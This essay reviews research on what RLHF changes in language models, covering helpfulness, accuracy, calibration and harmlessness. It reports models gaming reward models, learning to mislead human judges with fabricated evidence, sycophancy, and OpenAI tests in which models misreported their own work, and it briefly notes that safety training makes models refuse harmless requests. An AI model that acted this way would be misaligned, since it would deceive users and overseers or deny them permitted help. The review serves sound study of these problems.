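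*RLHF Deciphered*, a critical review from April 2024, notes in its limitations section that the literature lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT models change with scale. Later that year, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reported scores for a 405-billion-parameter model after each stage of its training. The middle stage was DPO, so the scores are evidence about preference tuning in the broad sense. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model picks the model's answers over a reference model's, with a correction for length.

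| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the win rate by 19 points but the overall average by only two. The score on competition mathematics fell, then rose above its earlier level after the model trained on problems with checkable answers. In this model, preference tuning affected how often a judge preferred the answers far more than how many problems the model could solve. These results would be less favourable to DPO if human raters disagreed with the judge.

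### Are a thousand good examples enough?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that RLHF might be largely unnecessary. They proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it only which style and format to use. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to teach these. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the others.

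Crowdworkers then compared the model, called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA did better than the fifth model, which was the same size and had trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

These results show that SFT on a small, carefully chosen set can produce a good assistant, but not that RLHF adds nothing, because the models came from different companies and had different base models. DaVinci003 may have lost because of its base model rather than RLHF. The percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour, so raters strictly preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's on 57% of the prompts and Claude's on 54%. Claude had 52 billion parameters, fewer than LIMA, and Anthropic had trained it by reinforcement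 learning with AI feedback.

The test may also have favored LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they admitted that the group who wrote them had been in close contact with the group who wrote training examples. The natural next experiment was to apply RLHF to LIMA and have people compare the two versions.

Meta did something similar on a larger scale two months later. The Llama 2 researchers cited LIMA and agreed that a limited number of clean examples could be enough for good SFT, but they then used RLHF and reported large further gains. The two positions are compatible if a few examples teach a model to act as an assistant and comparisons then teach it which of its answers people prefer.

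LIMA supports the case for RLHF on one point. In experiments with a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that better and more varied examples improved its answers, but more examples of the same kind did not necessarily help. If extra examples add little, the larger amount of human labor behind InstructGPT's RLHF stage is less likely to explain its 73% win rate over the SFT model.

### RLHF after seven other stages

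In September 2026, researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division calls RLHF the industry standard, published a detailed test of what RLHF adds to a modern recipe. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it with SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and following instructions, then three stages of agent training, and finally RLHF. Their SFT stage used 9 million examples, 9,000 times as many as LIMA's. They saw it as a way to build abilities, including mathematics and tool use, as well as to teach a format.

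They did RLHF last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit. They measured the result on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers to a fixed set of prompts. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. In the final run, scores on the other tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

In earlier trial runs, training on an unfiltered set of conversation prompts noticeably damaged the model's other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. With a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, apparently because the reward model could not reliably score answers to complicated prompts. It was no more reliable on prompts with complex constraints or on agent tasks. The successful run used 75,815 filtered prompts from the data Anthropic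 released with its 2022 assistant, and penalized long answers.

Amazon's rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the company hired no raters for this work. The researchers used "RLHF" to mean reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. A company can therefore run an RLHF stage without collecting new human preferences, but the results then depend on how well somebody else's reward model reflects what the company's users prefer. Chang and colleagues did not test this with people.

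The gains are better evidence for RLHF than a comparison with a base model would be, since seven earlier stages had not produced them. They fit what Timbers said of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, where RLHF was also the last stage. But the judge was again a language model, and no control run gave the model a similar amount of some other training. Even after RLHF, Rufus-Air's 53.0% for creative writing was below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the version trained by the base model's own developer.

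The instruction-following stage of Rufus-Air's training arguably did as much for helpfulness as RLHF. It raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, from 63.8 to 77.8, and on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8. A language model supplied the rewards in that stage by marking answers against rubrics. Most of Rufus-Air's training was not RLHF, so RLHF can't be credited with all of its helpfulness.

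### Over-optimization

Besides the damage seen in Amazon's trial runs, training against a reward model carries the risk of over-optimization, which Stiennon and colleagues showed with human judges in 2020. They trained a series of summarizers against the same reward model, allowing each to move further from its starting point than the last. Labelers' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. By the end, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

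Following this curve in detail would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, whose scores they treated as the truth, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller models and recorded the gold model's score during training.

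For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The constant $a$ reflects how fast real quality improves at first, and $b$ how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. Quality is highest where the slope of the curve is zero:

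$$a - b - b\log d = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = e^{\,a/b-1}.$$

At that point the gold score is $b$ times $d$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, which are illustrative constants and not values from the experiment, the gold score peaks at about 3.1, when $d = e^{2.33}$, or about 10.3.

| Distance from the start, $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 0.0 |

The model gets more than four-fifths of the benefit by the time it is halfway to the peak. At a distance of 28, it is no better than when it started. A developer who watched only the smaller reward model's score would get no warning, because that score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

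A better reward model moves the peak further out. In the experiment, $a$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, while $b$ was smaller for larger models. If $b$ fell from 0.3 to 0.25 in the example, the peak would move to a distance of about 20 and the highest gold score would rise from 3.1 to 5.0. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this gap remains.

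The experiment also cast doubt on the usual safeguard, a KL penalty. The penalty kept the model from drifting as far, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend on their settings. The formula can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinite slope. The gold model was also more consistent than real people.

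DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Developers can delay the peak by collecting new comparisons as the language model changes. Anthropic tested this with two training runs that used the same settings and the same number of comparisons. The first run used only comparisons of the initial model's answers, while in the second, two-thirds of the comparisons were of answers by improved versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model from the second run. Meta, which collected new comparisons every week for Llama 2, checked its reward model against a second one and saw no sign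 of over-optimization.

Whether people prefer an RLHF model depends partly on when its developer stopped training and on whether anyone checked its answers independently of the reward model. Rufus-Air's reward model stayed fixed throughout RLHF, which is a good reason to keep this kind of training short.

### Loss of variety

RLHF also tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF models gave less varied answers than SFT models. The Anthropic team had run into the problem a year earlier and kept several versions of its assistant in use at once, partly so that crowdworkers would still have a range of answers to compare.

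The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and people prefer the first 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148, so the model writes the first answer more than 99% of the time. The weight would have to be 1 to match the raters' split of 62 to 38. A mild preference among raters can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that more than a third of them preferred. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make this point in the title of a 2026 paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, where "mode collapse" means that a model settles on a few typical outputs.

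RLHF may reduce the variety of a model's answers more for some kinds of request than for others. Meta had successive versions of Llama 2 answer ten factual and ten creative prompts 25 times each, and measured how much the wording overlapped. On factual prompts such as "What is the capital of?", the later versions gave nearly the same answer each time, even at settings meant to make answers more random. On creative prompts such as "Write a poem", they kept more of their variety. Less variety is welcome when a question has only one right answer, but twenty prompts are too few to settle whether the effect differs in this way.

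RLHF can also reduce a model's overall variety while increasing its useful variety. Suppose a base model writes ten different stories, of which only two are readable, and an RLHF model writes ten readable stories with five different plots. The RLHF model gives a reader more choice, though it would score as less varied on a simple measure of overlap. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, a paper from April 2025, considers variety and quality together.

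Training with verifiable rewards can also make a model's answers less diverse, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) discusses, so a lab that replaced RLHF with automatic checks would not necessarily avoid the problem. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) covers a related loss in how far a prompt can steer a model towards different perspectives.

Win rates don't measure how similar a model's answers are to each other, because a rater sees only one answer from each model. Each of a hundred people who ask for a wedding speech might prefer the RLHF model's version, even if all hundred speeches are nearly the same.

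## Does RLHF make answers more accurate?

RLHF has roughly doubled some models' scores on questions about popular misconceptions. It barely changed GPT-4's exam results, and InstructGPT invented details more often after RLHF than the version trained only on example answers. AWS's claim that RLHF makes a model more accurate is broader than this evidence supports. IBM claims more specifically that OpenAI's research at the launch of GPT-4 "showed that RLHF doubled accuracy on adversarial questions".

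### Where IBM's figure comes from

IBM is almost certainly referring to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In its launch announcement for GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but that there was "a large gap" after RLHF. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI put accuracy at around 60%, compared with 30% for "an earlier version", which may not have been the same model immediately before RLHF.

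OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two of the questions. One asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and GPT-4 correctly chose "yes" over two versions of the proverb that says you can't. The other asks for the surname of an American rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins. People often write the wrong options, which makes a language model more likely to choose them.

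A low score on TruthfulQA does not mean that a model lacks knowledge. Before RLHF, the GPT-4 base model answered 86.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. Its training data probably included both the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks and the fact that old dogs can learn them. RLHF could raise the model's TruthfulQA score by making it more likely to answer with the fact than the proverb, without teaching it anything new.

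Ordinary human preferences may not explain the whole rise either. OpenAI attributed it to its measures against hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements presented as fact. For some of the reward model's training data, OpenAI paired an answer containing hallucinations with a new one that GPT-4 judged to be free of them. This is AI feedback aimed at factual errors, so a company that only asked people which answer they preferred might not get the same result. OpenAI also said it had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions were in its RLHF data.

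GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. That gain is not evidence that RLHF improves accuracy, because both models were trained with it.

### InstructGPT's invented details

OpenAI published scores for InstructGPT before any fine-tuning, after SFT and after RLHF. The scores combine the results for all model sizes and come from *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that introduced the model.

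| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answers with invented details (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

OpenAI correctly reported that InstructGPT makes up facts less often than GPT-3. The rate fell by more than half. But all of that improvement came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate answers written by people. SFT cut the rate to 7.8%, and RLHF then more than doubled it. On TruthfulQA, however, SFT lowered the model's score slightly and RLHF doubled it.

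The two measures test different things. Labelers counted invented details in tasks such as summarization, where the whole answer should come from the supplied text. TruthfulQA supplies no text and tests whether a model repeats myths. A model can therefore learn to stop repeating myths and still add plausible but invented details to a summary.

Longer answers might explain much of the rise in invented details. The labelers recorded whether an answer contained any, so an answer with more statements is more likely to be marked. If each statement has a 2% chance of being invented, an answer with four statements has about a 7.8% chance of containing an invention ($1 - 0.98^4$), and one with nine has about a 16.6% chance ($1 - 0.98^9$). Going from four statements to nine would therefore produce nearly all of the increase, even if each statement was as reliable as before. This is only a possibility,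 because OpenAI's table does not include the length of the answers. In a separate test of toxicity, however, Ouyang and colleagues did suspect that the SFT model was writing very short answers.

The labelers' instructions may explain part of the gain on TruthfulQA. Ouyang and colleagues told the labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and suspected that the reward model learned to favor hedging as a result. With a prompt to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods.

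A hedged answer can still be inaccurate, though. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that "some experts believe" the practice helps the brain come out of its altered state, but that there was no hard scientific evidence for such theories. The answer sounds cautious, but the experts are made up. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model went along with the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one.

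Other researchers did not find the same gain on TruthfulQA. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell by an average of 25% across several models trained with PPO or DPO. Most of the fall came from SFT, which also lowered InstructGPT's score slightly. The preference stage doubled the score in OpenAI's training, but in the later study it did not make up for the loss from SFT. RLHF's effect on this test therefore seems to depend on the model and the feedback, so OpenAI's result is not necessarily typical.

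### GPT-4's exams and its confidence

Exams are a better guide than TruthfulQA to how much a model knows. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF did not significantly affect it. OpenAI was blunter in the launch announcement, writing that RLHF "does not improve exam performance" and makes it worse "without active effort" to prevent this.

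In OpenAI's own evidence, RLHF came with a large gain on questions chosen to mislead and a gain of 0.3 points on questions meant to test knowledge. IBM mentions only the gain on misleading questions.

RLHF may also affect calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Askell and colleagues counted calibration as part of honesty. A model that gives 80% probability to each of 100 answers but gets only 60 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

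Researchers often summarize this as the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence, and 55 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, its error is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05$, or 0.125.

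OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, using the probabilities the model gave to options A to D. It found that the base model was "highly calibrated" but that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". OpenAI did not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training, but the reward objective is a plausible cause.

Suppose that, on some set of questions, the base model gives its top answer a 60% probability and is right 60% of the time. If reward training makes that answer five times as likely relative to the alternatives, its probability rises to about 88%. The model still picks the same answer and is still right 60% of the time, but it is now overconfident by 28 percentage points. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) similarly attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse, the same concentration on favored answers that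 reduces the variety of a model's answers.

If 70% of the training answers to a type of question say one thing and 30% another, a model trained to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes its loss by matching those proportions. A model rewarded for the better answer does best by always giving the more common one. In experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that SFT reduced the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. Since GRPO is the usual algorithm for verifiable rewards, replacing preferences with automatic checks may not fix this miscalibration. As a remedy, the paper proposed another round of SFT on the model's own answers after reinforcement learning.

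Poor calibration matters even if accuracy stays the same. A developer can have a well-calibrated model search for documents or pass a question to a person when its confidence is low, but this is much less useful if the model is almost always confident. Users see the model's words rather than its internal probabilities, and the two can differ. The confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude state in words when asked has often been better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

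### When judges approve wrong answers

RLHF could also make errors harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by having people judge answers from a model before and after RLHF, without telling them which version wrote each answer.

In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions, and the judges earned more for correct decisions.

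Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on examples, then trained them with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reasonably imitated their judges, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

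In the table below, the approval column shows the change in how often judges accepted an answer. The next two columns show, before and after RLHF, how often judges were wrong overall and how often they accepted an incorrect answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
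| Reading, Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's code, so lack of effort does not explain their poor results.

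Both versions of the reading model produced false evidence, but judges found the RLHF version's fabrications more convincing. One answer about academic publishing contained made-up quotations full of statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The RLHF programming model's code was harder to follow and passed the simple tests people tended to write. One of its programs passed every test that the judge devised but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

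Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study also missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Models can also learn sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, when raters reward it.

However, the reading experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models were not given the passage. The reward models scored only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The language model received only a short part of the passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

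A model that can't see the passage can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With a reward model trained on general human preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

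The corrected experiment is some of the clearest evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy, although it covers only one task and one kind of reward model. The reward model had learned people's general preferences, not the answers to these questions, but it could now compare each argument with the passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether judges would still have accepted more of the remaining errors. The original paper's first author told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids and that the paper did not mention the restriction.

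The programming result is less affected but has other problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Only ten people judged the programs, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant.

The set-up resembles lab practice in some ways: SFT followed by PPO was standard, Arena votes are a real source of preference data, and paid raters do work quickly. But a lab would want to give the reward model any document that an answer was about, and would not normally reward a program for passing only two easy tests. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so judges with three minutes could only skim it. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the judges nor the reward can check an answer properly, but its error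 rates are not estimates for commercial chatbots.

### Rewarding accuracy directly

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness, using the answer key for the reading task and the full set of tests for the programs. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So reinforcement learning itself had not prevented the earlier models from becoming more accurate. They had learned to persuade because their rewards encouraged it.

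Open questions such as "Who was Marie Curie?" rarely have answer keys. Developers can instead have a model write several answers, then check each one claim by claim, as evaluators do with long answers. They can use the share of true claims as a reward for reinforcement learning, or pair accurate answers with less accurate ones and train the model on the pairs with DPO.

The score used as the reward affects how much the model writes. Suppose one biography makes 20 claims, of which 16 are true, and another makes five, all true. A reward based on the share of true claims favors the short biography, 100% to 80%, although it has 11 fewer true claims. A reward of one point per true claim, minus one per false claim, favors the longer biography, 12 to 5, despite its four errors. Both scores are valid, but a developer who uses the first may get a model that avoids mistakes by saying little.

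Another approach is to reward a model for expressing the right amount of doubt. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence that help readers judge what to believe. On biographies, the paper reports that this small model had a lower calibration error than GPT-4 did with an ordinary prompt. Some of the benefit is available without further training, since asking GPT-4 to express its uncertainty reduced its calibration error from 0.282 to 0.210 and raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 76.0%.

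These methods are a more promising way to improve accuracy than collecting general preferences, but they give little support to AWS's claim about human feedback. The training is RLHF only in the broad sense if fact-checking determines which of two answers is better, and it is closer to verifiable rewards if the check supplies the reward itself. OpenAI's training of GPT-4 falls between these two cases, because its reward model learned both from human choices and from pairs of answers that GPT-4 had screened for hallucinations.

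### Why guessing pays

Even a reward based on correct answers can encourage false ones if it treats an admission of ignorance as a failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some false statements arise in pretraining, where a model cannot always tell facts from plausible errors, and persist because most tests reward guessing. They compare language models to students who guess on hard exam questions because a blank answer earns no marks. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

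The usual scoring, like a typical verifiable reward, gives one point for a correct answer and zero for any other response. A guess with a 25% chance of being right therefore earns 0.25 points more on average than "I don't know".

A test that counts only correct answers can rank the less reliable model first. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first admits that it doesn't know the other 40. The second guesses among four options on each question it doesn't know and gets ten right by luck. The second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

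A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c,$$

which is greater than zero only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three, it should be more than 75% sure. In the example above, even a one-point penalty would leave the guesser with 40 points and the cautious model with 60.

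*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It also lists SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software. The criticism is less persuasive there, because a developer who needs working code gains little from "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want to change how such established tests are scored. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would be enough while leaderboards still reward guesses.

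This argument applies most directly to developers who use test scores to choose between models, and to training with verifiable rewards. It applies to RLHF only if the people comparing answers also prefer a confident guess to "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says they often do. But the InstructGPT labelers were told to reward humility, and the resulting model hedged too much. RLHF can therefore push a model towards guessing or away from it, depending on what the raters reward.

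### Accuracy tests in late 2026

Developers now also test accuracy on questions from real use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often a model's new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was largest at settings that gave the models little time to reason, so longer reasoning is unlikely to account for all of it.

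Such a test is closer to everyday use than a list of trivia questions, but it can exaggerate a new model's improvement. If an older and a newer model each got 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with 60 errors in common, the newer model would get 40 right on a test made from the older model's errors, despite being no more accurate overall. OpenAI did not say how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the size of this effect is unclear. OpenAI warns that error rates on the test are much higher than in ordinary use because it selected difficult cases.

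Users also flag only the errors they notice, so a collection of flagged conversations would mostly lack the convincing mistakes that fooled Wen and colleagues' judges. A model could improve on those conversations while its less obvious errors remained as common as before.

OpenAI also reported gains for Astra on two health tests. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5, after OpenAI deducted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It made this deduction because longer answers can meet more of the marking criteria without being more useful. The gain on the original HealthBench was smaller, from 57.0 to 58.3. These scores cover the quality and safety of medical answers as well as their accuracy.

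Two further tests measured how often models misreported their own work. In one, OpenAI gave the models a task that normally requires a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often. Neither result is much evidence of how well the models know history or medicine, but a false report that a program has passed its tests can do as much harm as a wrong date.

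None of these gains can be credited to RLHF. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are different models, and OpenAI does not say whether it used people's comparisons of answers to train Astra. OpenAI published GPT-4's exam scores with and without RLHF, but its hallucination results for Astra compare only finished models.

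## Does RLHF make models less harmful?

RLHF can make a model much less likely to help with harmful requests if the comparisons include such requests and the raters prefer the safe answer. The early evidence was weaker, as RLHF barely changed the toxicity of InstructGPT's answers and did not reduce its measured bias. Training for safety also tends to make models refuse harmless requests, so labs have added written rules, AI judges and filters outside the model.

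### InstructGPT's toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web for a model to continue. An automatic classifier scored the continuations, and labelers rated continuations of 1,729 prompts by GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT.

Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on its instructions. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The most likely explanation is that RLHF had taught InstructGPT to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Complying with such requests was roughly what the labelers had rewarded, because they had put helpfulness first during training.

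Most of the small drop in toxicity came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before RLHF. OpenAI's launch post for InstructGPT gives toxicity scores of 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.199 after SFT and 0.196 after RLHF. Labelers rated the SFT model the least toxic of the three, although they also liked its text least.

For bias, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences designed to expose stereotypes, for example about gender and occupation. They calculated how likely the model was to write each sentence of a pair. If $p$ is the relative probability of one of them, the score is the entropy,

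$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A model with no preference has $p = 0.5$ and scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model that favors one sentence over the other by 80% to 20% scores 0.72 bits. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, but when told to be respectful it scored lower, which means it was more biased.

This measure shows how strongly a model prefers one sentence over the other, but not which one it prefers. A model that prefers the stereotyped sentence by 80% to 20% scores 0.72, as does one that prefers the other sentence by the same margin. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the instructed models were more certain of their outputs whether or not those outputs were stereotyped. The lower score may therefore reflect overconfidence more than prejudice, but it is still no evidence that RLHF made the model fairer.

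### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic's 2022 assistant is a better test because its developers collected comparisons specifically about harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two sets of conversations. In one, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the better answer. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into helping with something like a bank robbery and picked the more harmful answer, which the developers then treated as the rejected one in training.

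The two sets reflected opposite preferences, so a reward model trained on only one did much worse on the other than the 50% expected from guessing. For example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness would score a complete plan for a robbery above a refusal. Reward models trained on both sets could learn when each preference applied, and larger ones handled different mixtures of the two sets better.

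Anthropic then trained some assistants on the helpfulness comparisons alone and others on the harmlessness comparisons as well. In their later work on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues reported that crowdworkers found it significantly easier to draw harmful answers from the helpfulness-only assistants. Both kinds of assistant had been through RLHF, so the difference came from the harmlessness data rather than from RLHF itself.

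Picking the worse answer at every turn also made conversations get worse as they continued. This produced many examples of bad behaviour but few of a model handling a difficult request well. The Anthropic team thought that this caused subtle problems in training and was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. The helpfulness-trained models did best on standard tests of helpfulness. The harmlessness-trained models did better on tests where a superficially helpful answer is imprecise or misleading, including one on factuality. Some training against harm may therefore also make a reward model less likely to favor answers that only seem helpful. The paper still finds that training a single reward model for both goals creates tension between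 them.

One approach is to have raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other complies in a well-organized way. A rater who has to pick a single "better" answer must decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, raters rank the answers once for each, and also label each answer as harmful or harmless.

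The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $r$, and the harm judgments train a cost model $c$, which should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The training looks for the model that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,y)\,] \le 0.$$

In practice it maximizes $r - \lambda c$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above zero, so that harm counts for more, and falls once the average is below zero, so that helpfulness counts for more. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe answers could in principle compensate for a few dangerous ones.

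Over three rounds of RLHF, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was a small model that had already learned to follow instructions from examples, so this is a before-and-after comparison of the RLHF stage alone. There was no control in which the same model simply learned to imitate good refusals, which might have achieved much of the same reduction.

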